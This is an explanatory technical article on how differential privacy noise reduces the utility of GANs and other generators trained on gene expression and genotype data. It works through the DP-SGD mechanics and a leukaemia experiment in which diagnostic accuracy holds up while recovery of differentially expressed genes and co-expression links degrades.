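# Utility loss in differentially private GANs trained on genomic and other high-dimensional data

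## Differential privacy, generative adversarial networks and genomic data

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning model that learns from real records and then produces synthetic ones that resemble them. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any published result can depend on one person's record. Researchers combine the two by adding random noise while the GAN trains, so they can release the synthetic records in place of the real ones. The noise also makes the synthetic records less useful. Genomic data, with thousands of measurements on perhaps a few hundred people, are a hard case for the method.

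A hospital might hold tumour samples from 300 cancer patients and have measured the activity of 20,000 genes in each. Other researchers want the data, to check the hospital's findings or to pool the data with their own. Oestreich, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Privacy considerations for sharing genomics data* that the need to pool is especially strong for such data, because the number of genes often calls for more patients than one study can recruit. But health data are seldom easy to share. Rajotte, Bergen and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic data as an enabler for machine learning applications in medicine*, cite four attempts to obtain the individual-level data behind published articles, which had success rates of 58%, 46%, 14% and 0%. They name privacy concerns as a key barrier.

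Synthetic data do not guarantee privacy, even though no artificial record needs to correspond to a particular patient, because a model can memorise the records it trained on. Chen, Kerkouche and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Biologically Plausible and Private Gene Expression Data Generation*, found significant privacy risks in generators they had trained on gene expression data without protection. Rajotte and colleagues regard differential privacy as the only protection for synthetic data whose strength can be predicted in advance.

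### Two kinds of genomic data

A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA before it makes the matching protein, so the number of copies shows how active the gene is. Gene expression data consist of these counts, usually from RNA sequencing. Bulk sequencing averages over the cells in a sample, while single-cell sequencing measures each cell separately. In a bulk dataset, each row is one patient's sample and each column is one gene. Expression varies with tissue, disease and treatment, which makes the data medically useful.

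Genotype data record the DNA letters a person inherited at positions where people commonly differ, called single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs). People carry two copies of most chromosomes, so at a SNP with variants A and B a person is AA, AB or BB, which analysts usually code as 0, 1 or 2. These values stay essentially fixed for life, and close relatives share many of them.

Both kinds of data have very many variables. *SynOmicsBench* (Trinh, Woillard and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for synthetic cancer data, uses expression data from three groups of patients on immunotherapy. Chen and colleagues use a larger leukaemia dataset, which they cut from over 12,000 genes to 958 "landmark" genes, chosen because analysts can use their activity to infer that of about 20,000 others.

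| Expression dataset | People | Genes | Genes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | 311 | 40,934 | 132 |
| Melanoma | 121 | 18,760 | 155 |
| Lung cancer | 152 | 21,969 | 145 |
| Leukaemia, all genes | 1,181 | over 12,000 | over 10 |
| Leukaemia, landmark genes | 1,181 | 958 | 0.8 |

Even the reduced leukaemia set has many more columns than the field's common test datasets, which have a few dozen. Genotype data can have more still. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) used arrays that read roughly 500,000 SNPs per person, though researchers often select a much smaller set before they train a model. A few genetic collections also cover a very large number of people. The All of Us programme in the United States, for example, has made individual-level data on 329,084 participants available to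 researchers. A single hospital is more likely to have data on hundreds of patients, or a few thousand.

### Why such records identify people

Removing names does not make a record anonymous. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) recounts the best-known demonstration. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released state employees' health records without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20, compared birth dates, sex and zip codes across the two datasets, and found one record that matched the state's governor.

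The problem is worse with DNA, because the measurements themselves can identify a person. According to Oestreich and colleagues, 30 to 80 independent SNPs are enough to single out one person, and an array reads hundreds of thousands. Deleting the sensitive parts does not help much. When James Watson published his genome, he withheld one gene, APOE, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but other researchers soon showed that neighbouring SNPs revealed the same information.

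Summary statistics such as published allele frequencies can also reveal who took part in a study. Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already has a person's genotype can tell whether that person's DNA is in a pool, even when it makes up less than 0.1% of the total, by adding up tiny shifts in variant frequencies across all the SNPs. An attempt to learn whether a given person's record was in a dataset is called a membership inference attack. Such attacks matter for GANs because a trained generator is also a kind of summary of its cohort.

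An attacker can infer some of a person's inherited variants from gene expression data, because these variants influence how active many genes are. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* (Thomas, Mackes and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2012 study in which Schadt and colleagues inferred 1,000 SNPs from each person's expression data, then matched 97.1% of expression records to the right SNP record in a simulated population of 300 million. *Privacy of single-cell gene expression data* (Cho, 2024) reports similar linking for single-cell data, with over 80% accuracy in one setting. Expression data do vary over time and do not directly record anyone's DNA sequence, and *FPLIER* (2026), a paper on analysing expression data across institutions, describes them as generally less sensitive than genotypes.

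The 2012 method matched far fewer records when its training and test data came from different manufacturers' equipment, and Thomas and colleagues found no demonstration of an attack that goes from expression data to a named person. For genetic databases in general, *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, a review from Vanderbilt University, describes the risk of re-identification as non-trivial, but not currently significant if the database is properly maintained. The case for strong protection is thus weaker for expression data than for genotypes, which affects how much damage to the data a hospital should accept in return for that protection.

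### The guarantee

Any method that publishes exact answers can reveal private information when someone combines two of them. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a firm with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person and announces a new average of $505,000. The new employee's salary must therefore be $630,000. The remedy is to make the published answer partly random, because no rule about which averages look harmless would reliably prevent such disclosures.

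Differential privacy specifies how random. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a result with some randomness in it: a noisy average, say, or a trained GAN. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta .$$

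In *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in plain terms that, under differential privacy, changing one record cannot alter the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε, except with a small probability δ. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean a stricter guarantee.

Because ε is an exponent, the factor e^ε grows quickly, from about 2.7 at ε = 1 to 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Suppose a patient has a 1 in 100,000 chance of some harm, such as an insurer singling them out, if the hospital leaves their record out of the training data. Including the record can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 100,000 at ε = 1, about 0.15% at ε = 5, and 22% at ε = 10, plus δ in each case. These are worst-case limits, and the actual risk may be far lower, but the guarantee at ε = 10 provides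 little protection by itself.

The value of δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset, because a procedure that published each patient's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition of differential privacy even with ε = 0. With 1,000 patients and δ = 1/1,000, it would expose one patient on average. With δ = 1/100,000, the chance that it exposed anybody would be about 1%.

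Differential privacy limits only the effect of a person's participation. If a study shows that a certain expression pattern predicts relapse, an insurer can use that finding against anyone with the pattern, including people who were never in the study. The guarantee also covers one person at a time. With δ = 0, the bound for a family of k people in the same cohort is kε instead of ε. This matters for genetic data because a person's record also carries information about their relatives.

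The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed differential privacy, according to NIST, the American standards agency. NIST has also issued guidelines to help organisations judge software vendors' claims about the technique.

### Adding the noise and keeping count of it

The amount of noise that a result needs depends on how much one person can change it. The sensitivity of a calculation f is the largest change that adding or removing one person can cause:

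$$\Delta=\max_{D,D'}\lVert f(D)-f(D')\rVert_2 ,$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance if f returns a list of numbers. A count of patients who carry a variant has sensitivity 1. A sum of raw expression values has no fixed limit, so an analyst must first cap each person's contribution.

The Gaussian mechanism adds to every number in the result an independent random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The classical rule is that

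$$\sigma\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

suffices for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For the count of carriers, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000, σ comes to about 9.7 people. If 120 of the hospital's 300 patients carry the variant, the published figure will usually fall somewhere between 110 and 130, which is tolerable. The noise would be the same size if there were 12,000 carriers among 30,000 patients, and there nobody would notice it.

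The classical proof of the Gaussian mechanism's noise formula covers only ε below 1, though papers often quote the formula without that condition. Zhao and colleagues identified values of ε and δ for which the formula gives too little noise. With δ = 1/100,000, the formula still holds at ε = 5, but at ε = 10 the true δ is more than twice the stated one. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) provides an exact calibration that works for any ε.

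A hospital will rarely publish just one number, and training a neural network involves thousands of separate calculations on the same patients. Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss from repeated calculations on the same data. In the simplest one, the εs and δs add, so two releases at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 2. For many small releases, a sharper theorem gives a much lower total. A thousand steps at ε = 0.01 each add up to ε = 10 under the simple theorem but only about 1.6 under the sharper one, which adds 1/100,000 to δ. Private training of neural networks would rarely be practical without tighter bounds like this.

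Older methods lack this accounting. Fioretto and colleagues discuss k-anonymity, which blurs details such as age and zip code until at least k people in a dataset look alike. In their example, a state and a credit company each release a dataset with k = 4, and a woman named Marcia is in both. Only one credit score appears in her group in both datasets, so it must be hers.

The last property, post-processing, means that anything computed from an (ε, δ)-differentially private result, without going back to the real data, satisfies the same guarantee. This holds because any statement about the computed quantity is also a statement about the original result, which the definition already covers. An attacker therefore cannot weaken the bound with more computing power or future datasets.

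### How a GAN works, and where privacy enters

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator takes a list of random numbers, z, and turns it into an artificial record. The discriminator takes a record, real or artificial, and returns a score for how real it looks. Training alternates between them. One step adjusts the discriminator so that it separates real records from artificial ones more accurately, and the next adjusts the generator so that its records score higher. In the standard form the discriminator D returns a probability between 0 and 1, and the two networks, with adjustable parameters φ for the discriminator and θ for the generator G, pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

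$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D_\phi(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_z}\big[\log\big(1-D_\phi(G_\theta(z))\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average over real records and is high when the discriminator scores them near 1. The second is the average over artificial records and is high when the discriminator scores them near 0. If the generator reproduced the real distribution perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than score every record one half.

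This objective works badly when the discriminator wins too easily, as it can when there are few real records and thousands of columns. Every artificial record then scores close to 0, the second term is almost flat, and the generator gets little indication of which way to improve. The Wasserstein variant, which Chen and colleagues use for their private GAN, drops the logarithms and lets the discriminator return any number:

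$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{data}}}\big[D_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_z}\big[D_\phi(G_\theta(z,y),y)\big].$$

Here y is a label, such as the patient's disease. Both networks receive it, so a user can request records of a particular type. The method also limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change between similar records. Under that limit, the largest gap any discriminator can reach between the average scores of real and artificial records equals the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of records into the other. This distance shrinks steadily as the artificial records approach the real ones, even before the two sets overlap, so the generator still gets a usable direction for improvement.

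In both versions, only the discriminator handles real patients' records. Chen and colleagues therefore train it with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which caps each person's influence on a training step and then adds Gaussian noise. Composition over all the steps gives the total privacy budget. The generator learns about the patients only through the discriminator, so by post-processing, the generator and everything it produces have the same (ε, δ) guarantee. The hospital can publish the generator or a million synthetic patients without using more of the budget.

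The argument holds only if no other step in the pipeline uses the real data without adding noise, and in practice one often does. Chen and colleagues rescaled each gene with the mean and standard deviation of the real dataset and treated the share of patients with each disease as public, which they describe as common practice in research evaluations. They warn that a real release would also have to protect these steps and the choice of training settings, which could considerably reduce utility further on small biomedical datasets.

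## What utility means, and what was lost on leukaemia gene expression

How much the noise harms a synthetic dataset depends on how people use it. A researcher using the hospital's synthetic patients to build a diagnostic test needs records that separate one disease from another. Someone looking for drug targets needs to know which genes behave differently in each disease, and data that works well for diagnosis can still mislead them. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) concludes that utility has no universal definition, because the same synthetic data can be useful for one task and useless for another. *Toward Reliable Synthetic Omics*, a study of generators for gene expression data, likewise finds no objective consensus on how to evaluate them. Researchers mostly rely on three kinds of measure, and readers can easily mistake a good score on one for a good score on all three.

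### Accuracy, fidelity and biology

The most common measure of utility is synthetic-to-real accuracy. An analyst trains a classifier only on synthetic records, then measures how often it correctly diagnoses real patients whose records were not used to train the generator. Some diseases are much easier to tell apart than others, so the analyst also trains a classifier on real records and tests it on the same patients for comparison.

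*Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (2017) named this procedure "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" and compared it with the reverse, in which the classifier learns from real records and is tested on synthetic ones. The reverse test misses a common failure of GANs called mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of record in the real data. A classifier trained on real patients can still label those few kinds correctly, so the score stays high. A classifier trained on the synthetic records never learns about the missing kinds and misdiagnoses the real patients who belong to them, which lowers its score. But the score drops only in proportion to the number of such patients, so losing a rare disease barely changes it.

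Statistical fidelity is how closely the synthetic values resemble the real ones, whatever anyone plans to do with them. Chen and colleagues measure it one gene at a time with histogram overlap. They divide each gene's range of expression into bins and work out the share of real patients, p, and of synthetic patients, q, who fall into each bin. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in every bin, averaged over the d genes:

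$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{c}\min(p_{ic},\,q_{ic}),$$

where i is the gene and c the bin. If half the real patients have low expression of a gene and half have high, while the synthetic patients split 70 to 30, the overlap for that gene is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Identical histograms score 1. Because the calculation treats each gene separately, it ignores how the genes go together. Someone could shuffle every column of the real data independently, so that each artificial patient had one person's value for one gene and a stranger's for the next. The overlap would still be 1, although the shuffling would have destroyed any link between the genes and the disease.

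Another fidelity measure, distance to the closest record, compares whole records. For each synthetic patient, Chen and colleagues find the ten nearest real patients in the held-out set, by straight-line distance across all the genes, and average the ten distances. As a reference, they do the same for real training patients. A score far above the reference means that the synthetic patients do not look much like real ones. A score below it is harder to interpret, because records close to the average also score well. Suppose that all genes varied independently and by the same amount. The distance between two real patients would then reflect both patients' deviations from the average, while the distance between a real patient and the average would reflect only one patient's deviations and would typically be about 29% shorter. A generator that produced only the average patient would therefore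 score better than real patients on this measure.

Distance to the closest record is also used to measure privacy. Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala (2026), in *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data*, report it for this purpose because synthetic records very close to real ones may leak information about them. Papers therefore differ on whether a small distance is good or bad. The privacy interpretation is weaker. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from nine combinations of data and generator, and in seven of the nine every dataset passed the usual distance-based privacy test. Membership inference attacks still succeeded against many of the targeted records, and they worked equally well whether or not a dataset passed the test. The distance is best treated only as a rough measure of fidelity.

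Biological validity measures whether analysing the synthetic data leads to the same biological findings as analysing the real data. Two such findings are standard in gene expression research. One is the list of differentially expressed genes, those whose activity differs between two groups of patients according to a statistical test. Biologists use these lists to learn how a disease affects cells and which genes might be worth targeting with a drug. Chen and colleagues use a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the patients in both groups by their expression of a gene and checks whether one group has more high ranks than chance would explain. They count a gene as differentially expressed if the p-value is at most 0.05, and they treat genes that are more active in a disease separately from genes that are less active.

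The gene recovery rate is the share of genes differentially expressed in the real data that are also found in the synthetic data. With five disease classes there are ten possible pairs to compare, so the overall rate is

$$\text{gene recovery rate}=\frac{1}{2\times 10}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left(\text{TPR}^{\text{up}}+\text{TPR}^{\text{down}}\right),$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share recovered for one pair in one direction. By itself this number is easy to inflate. A generator whose output made every gene look different between every two diseases would recover 100% of the real list. The analyst therefore also needs the false positive rate, which is the share of genes with no difference in the real data that appear to differ in the synthetic data.

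False positives are a known problem with private synthetic data. Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?*, ran the same kind of rank test on data from five private methods, including a GAN. When two groups did not really differ, the test in many cases reported a difference far more often than its nominal error rate allows, especially at ε of 1 or less. This happens because the privacy noise shifts the two groups by different random amounts. The generator then reproduces that accidental gap in every record it makes, and the test cannot distinguish it from a real one. One simple histogram method kept the error rate valid at every privacy budget, but it needed a large original dataset and ε of at least 5 to detect real differences reasonably often.

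The other standard finding is co-expression. Genes that take part in the same process, such as fighting an infection, tend to become active together, and biologists look for these groups, called modules. They measure the link between two genes by the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A common cut-off for a meaningful link is r above 0.7. Here too, we need to count both the real links preserved in the synthetic data and the spurious ones added to it.

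### The experiment

The leukaemia data come from *Scalable Prediction of Acute Myeloid Leukemia Using High-Dimensional Machine Learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Perrakis and colleagues, 2020), which pooled blood and bone marrow samples from published studies to test whether software could diagnose acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). Of the 1,181 samples in its RNA sequencing set, 508 are AML and 634 belong to a mixed class of healthy people and patients with other diseases. The rest are 12 samples of acute lymphocytic, 14 of chronic myeloid and 13 of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia.

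Chen and colleagues trained five generators on the 958 landmark genes:

- The GAN is the Wasserstein GAN already described, trained with DP-SGD.
- The variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress records and rebuild them, without an adversary, and also trains with DP-SGD.
- Private-PGM adds noise to marginals, which here are tables of counts for each gene alone and for each gene together with the disease, then fits a graphical model to them and samples records from it.
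- PrivSyn adds noise to the same tables and adjusts a random dataset until it agrees with them.
- RON-Gauss compresses the data with a random projection and fits a noisy bell curve to each disease.

Private-PGM and PrivSyn work only with categorical data, so the team replaced each expression value with its quartile among patients. After generation, they replaced each quartile with its average value. In their preliminary tests, this conversion did not by itself affect the accuracy or biology scores.

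They ran each generator without noise and at ε = 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, with δ = 1/100,000. They did not go below ε = 5 because the generators failed to give reasonable results there. At ε = 50 the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, which in practice guarantees nothing, although the attacks they tried on the VAE did little better than guessing even at ε = 100.

### Diagnosis mostly survived

The task was to predict a patient's disease class using logistic regression, which gives every gene a weight and adds up the weighted values. Without noise, classifiers trained on synthetic data from every generator except the GAN were right for 86% to 98% of held-out patients. These scores were between 0.5% and 12% below the score from real data, which implies that real data gave about 98%. With noise, Private-PGM, PrivSyn and RON-Gauss stayed within 7.4% of the real-data score at ε = 5 and within 5.8% at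 ε = 100, so a twentyfold increase in the budget improved their scores by less than two points. The GAN generally did worst, and its scores varied a good deal from run to run.

Chen and colleagues describe almost all the methods as achieving seemingly near-perfect utility at ε of 10 or less, which is a success by the field's usual standard. But the task is easy. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues had already separated AML from all the other samples in this dataset with 99.1% accuracy, using a classifier that selects a subset of the genes, and they note that leukaemias have strong expression signals. Data can lose a lot of detail before such a difference becomes hard to detect. Some of the signal may also be unrelated to disease. The samples come from many laboratories, and the classifier's accuracy fell when the test patients came from studies that had contributed nothing to the training set.

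The fidelity scores show that synthetic data can lose much of the real data's detail without hurting the classifier. RON-Gauss scored as much as 85% below the real-data reference on histogram overlap, so the distributions of its individual genes looked almost nothing like the real ones, yet its classifiers still did well. This is possible because logistic regression needs only a weighted sum that falls on the correct side of a threshold. The GAN's overlap was 48.8% below the reference even without noise. For both generators, overlap was higher at ε = 5 than with no noise, which an effect of privacy can't explain. Chen and colleagues suspect that neither generator had learned the genes' distributions, so chance affected the score more than the noise did.

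The VAE did much better, with an overlap of about 80% without noise, 6.8% below the reference. Private-PGM and PrivSyn scored poorly, largely because the conversion to quarters leaves each gene with only four values, which can fill at most four of the histogram's 25 to 100 bins. They were also the only methods whose records were further from real patients than the reference. The VAE's records were 48% closer than the reference, which may partly reflect this measure's bias towards bland records. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the distances because the held-out set is small.

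### The gene lists did not

| Generator | Gene recovery without noise | Gene recovery with noise | False positives with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | about 75% | about 50% at ε = 100, then slowly lower | slightly higher than without noise |
| GAN | below 20% | below 20% | about 10% |
| Private-PGM | mediocre | highest of the five at ε ≤ 50 | up to about 35% |
| PrivSyn | nearly 100% | below VAE and Private-PGM at ε ≤ 50 | rising as ε falls |
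| RON-Gauss | mediocre | about 30% | rising until close to the recovery rate |

Without noise, two of the generators recovered most of the genes in the real lists. PrivSyn recovered nearly all of them, with almost no false positives, and the VAE recovered about three quarters. So a synthetic dataset of this size can preserve the biological signal. With noise, the VAE's rate fell to about 50% at ε = 100, which gives hardly any privacy, and continued to fall, though more slowly, as the budget tightened, while PrivSyn's rate fell even more.

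The GAN's gene recovery rate was below 20% both with and without noise. The noise could do little further damage because the generator had not learned the differences between diseases even without it. Noise could have done more damage to a GAN that had learned them. The leukaemia experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much noise harms GANs, though it is good evidence that this GAN was unsuitable for such data.

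The false positive rate of Private-PGM, which seems at first to be the best of the private methods, went from nearly zero without noise to around 35%. Its recovery rate rose slightly as the privacy budget got stricter because the extra noise, which cannot restore real information, created more apparent differences between diseases, and some of these happened to fall on genes that really do differ. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method generated more differentially expressed genes in general, whether or not they were biologically correct.

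We can roughly estimate how accurate such a list would be. Filienko and colleagues, who reran Private-PGM on the same data, measured a gene recovery rate of about 52% at ε = 10. Suppose that 300 of the 958 genes really differ between two diseases, and that the synthetic data recover half of them and wrongly flag 35% of the other 658. The list would contain 150 genes that really differ and about 230 that don't, so 39% of it would be correct, compared with 31% if the genes were picked at random. With RON-Gauss at the strictest budgets, where the recovery and false-positive rates were close together, the list would be about as accurate as a random one.

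Co-expression was also poorly preserved. Among the roughly 458,000 pairs formed by the 958 genes, Chen and colleagues first counted every pair with a positive correlation and a p-value below 0.05. With around a thousand patients, even a weak correlation of about 0.06 qualified. Without noise, the VAE reconstructed most of these links and added few false ones, while Private-PGM and PrivSyn reconstructed about half. With noise, the number of false links in the VAE's data more than doubled, and the number of correct ones fell steadily as the privacy budget shrank. The scores for Private-PGM and PrivSyn hardly changed.

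At a cut-off of 0.7, which biologists would be more likely to use, Private-PGM, PrivSyn and RON-Gauss produced no links, with or without noise. Private-PGM's tables record how each gene relates to the disease but not to other genes, so two genes in its synthetic data can be correlated only through their shared dependence on the disease. The GAN produced strong links in one of two runs without noise, and nearly all of them were wrong. It produced none with noise. Only the VAE produced strong links with noise, but far more of them were false than correct.

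Modules can survive even when many links between individual genes are lost, because a module's average activity in a disease depends on many genes. The VAE kept the pattern of active and inactive modules for AML, chronic myeloid leukaemia and the mixed class at ε = 100 and 50, and gradually lost it at lower ε. Private-PGM kept the pattern for the two large classes down to ε = 5 but lost it for the small classes at ε = 20 and below. PrivSyn's patterns began to degrade at ε = 50. Modules from the GAN and RON-Gauss had much the same activity in every disease. At ε of 10 or less, none of the five methods preserved the biology of the real data.

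### Thirty-nine patients out of 1,181

The small classes lost their patterns first, and accuracy is almost blind to them. The three rare leukaemias have 12 + 14 + 13 = 39 samples between them, or 3.3% of the 1,181. Imagine a classifier that can identify AML and the mixed class perfectly but has never learned that the three other diseases exist. It misdiagnoses all 39 of those patients and gets the other 1,142 right, so its accuracy is

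$$\frac{1181-39}{1181}=96.7\%.$$

This accuracy is only slightly below the roughly 98% that Chen and colleagues obtained from real data. A hospital that judged the synthetic data by accuracy could therefore consider it a success even if three of the four leukaemias had effectively disappeared from it. Even 98% accuracy on real data does not show that a classifier can recognise the rare diseases, because a 2% error rate is about 24 of the 1,181 patients, enough to include most of the 39 with those diseases.

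The same imaginary classifier scores only 40% if we average the accuracies within each class, because it gets 100% on two classes and 0% on three. But a test set contains few patients with rare leukaemias. When Filienko and colleagues held out a fifth of these data, the test set would have had about 236 patients, of whom about eight had one of the three rare leukaemias. With two or three patients per disease, one lucky diagnosis raises the accuracy for that class by 33 to 50 percentage points.

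The rare leukaemias count for much more in the gene recovery rate than in the accuracy score. The rate is an average over the ten pairs of classes, and only one pair, AML against the mixed class, involves no rare leukaemia. The 39 patients with rare leukaemias thus account for 3.3% of the accuracy score but affect 90% of the comparisons behind the gene recovery rate. Part of the gap between the two scores must come from this difference in weighting. The gene recovery rate also depends on comparisons between very few patients, such as 12 against 14, for which the gene list from the real data is unreliable. At a threshold of 0.05, about 48 of the 958 genes would pass the test in each direction by chance even if no gene differed. A generator loses points for not reproducing these chance results, so 100% is an unreasonable target. This cannot explain the whole loss, because PrivSyn without noise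 came close to 100% on the same comparisons.

### How far the result can be trusted

The team left its preprocessing unprotected, which makes the private generators look better than they would in a real release. For Private-PGM and PrivSyn, it calculated each gene's quartile boundaries and the average expression within each quartile from the real patients, without adding noise. Filienko and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, acknowledge that these averages have no formal privacy guarantee and may leak information. There are four exact averages per gene, or 3,832 in total, and Homer and colleagues' attack also combined many exact averages. Reducing the data to 958 genes helps the generators too. Chen and colleagues expect the limitations to become worse with a full set of genes, about twenty times as large.

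Other choices may have been unfair to the GAN. The team ran it with default settings that its developers had tuned for general tabular data. The VAE had no official private version, so they searched systematically for good values of its clipping bound, batch size and other settings. They tried fine-tuning the GAN's defaults in preliminary experiments and found no notable improvement. Still, the comparison is partly between an untuned and a tuned model, and another GAN might do better.

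Chen and colleagues also repeated their experiments only a few times, using two random splits into training and test data and two random draws of synthetic records. They could not control the random draw for Private-PGM and PrivSyn. They report the biological results for each split separately because such results cannot be averaged. Small differences between methods or between neighbouring values of ε could easily be due to chance, especially for the GAN, whose results varied most. The main effects are much larger, such as the VAE's fall from 75% to 50% and the rise in Private-PGM's false positives from near zero to 35%.

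### The same gap in other data

The gap between diagnosis and gene lists is not peculiar to the leukaemia data, though its size varies. Filienko and colleagues ran Private-PGM at ε = 10 on four datasets of roughly a thousand genes each, and averaged three runs:

| Dataset | People | Classes | Synthetic-to-real accuracy | Gene recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 1,181 | 5 | 92% | 52% |
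| AML subtypes | 1,224 | 14 | 71% | 53% |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 1,089 | 5 | 83% | 67% |
| Ten cancer tissue types | 4,323 | 10 | 96% | 86% |

The gap is widest for leukaemia and nearly closes for the ten cancer types, which have about four times as many patients and where tumours from different organs should differ in very many genes. These recovery rates come without false positive rates, so they may overstate how well the method works, as they did in the leukaemia experiment.

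A classifier can also keep its accuracy while relying on different genes. In *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* (Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues, 2026), classifiers trained on Private-PGM data at ε = 4 kept 94% to 99% of the real-data score on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks patients. But the genes that mattered most to them overlapped by only 4% to 18% with those that mattered most to classifiers trained on real patients. Privacy noise removed most of the overlap, but even without noise the best generator reached only 34% to 47%, so quite different sets of genes can evidently support the same diagnosis.

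## How the noise enters GAN training and what it does there

The leukaemia GAN did badly even without noise, so we have to look inside the training to see what the noise itself does. *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DPGAN, the method that most private GANs still start from. DPGAN trains a Wasserstein GAN in the usual way, except that it adds random noise to every update of the discriminator.

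### One private training step

Say the hospital has n patients and the discriminator has p adjustable parameters. One step of DP-SGD then goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch. Each patient enters it with probability q = B/n, so the batch holds B patients on average.
2. For each patient i in the batch, compute the gradient of the discriminator's loss. This is a list of p numbers, one per parameter, which give the change in the loss on that patient's record if the parameter rose slightly.
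3. If a patient's gradient is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add to each of the p totals an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by B and move the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

In symbols, the update uses

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+z\Big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I_p).$$

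Clipping (step 3) is necessary because a raw gradient can be arbitrarily long. After clipping, adding or removing one patient changes the sum by at most C, so C is the sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism applies. The noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the noise in units of C.

The trainer must also compute all the gradients in a batch at the same parameter values. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that if the parameters moved after each patient, as in classical stochastic gradient descent, one patient's record would also influence the gradients of every later patient in the batch. Capping that patient's own gradient would then no longer cap their influence.

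DPGAN handled step 3 differently. Xie and colleagues capped the discriminator's weights, at ±0.01 in their image experiments, and proved that this bounds the length of the gradients. Capping the weights avoids distorting individual gradients, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of weights in the network. In a wide network it can be far longer than any gradient that occurs, and the noise has to be scaled to the bound. Later private GANs generally clip the gradients instead.

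### Why only the discriminator needs noise

The generator needs no additional privacy noise because it learns only from the discriminator, whose privacy guarantee extends to it by post-processing. To update the generator, the trainer feeds artificial patients to the discriminator and calculates how each one's score would change if each gene were slightly more active. The trainer then adjusts the generator's parameters in the direction that raises the scores.

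Noise in the discriminator's weights also distorts what the generator learns. The simplest discriminator multiplies each gene's expression by a weight and adds up the results, so the generator learns to raise the genes with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. If a gene's weight is positive only because of the noise, the generator raises that gene in its artificial patients until later updates correct the weight. If the weights also depend on the disease label, the noise can push a gene up in one disease and down in another. A biologist studying the artificial patients would then see a difference between the two diseases that doesn't exist in real patients.

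*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes keeping the real records away from the generator as key to why private GANs resist membership inference attacks better than diffusion models do. In a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from corrupted records, the whole network trains on real records, and each record contributes several loss terms at every step.

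### The noise is longer than the signal

We can compare the length of the noise with the length of what it is hiding. The sum of B clipped gradients is at most BC long, and it reaches that length only if every patient's gradient points in exactly the same direction. The noise consists of p independent draws, each with variance σ²C², so its expected squared length is pσ²C². For large p its actual length is almost always close to σC√p. The clipping length cancels, as does the division by B, and

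$$\frac{\text{length of the noise}}{\text{largest possible signal}}=\frac{\sigma C\sqrt p}{BC}=\frac{\sigma\sqrt p}{B}.$$

Suppose the discriminator's first layer has 256 units, each with one weight per gene. With the 958 landmark genes, that layer alone has 245,248 weights. At σ = 1 and B = 64 the ratio is 495/64, or about 7.7. With 20,000 genes the layer has 5.12 million weights and the ratio is about 35.

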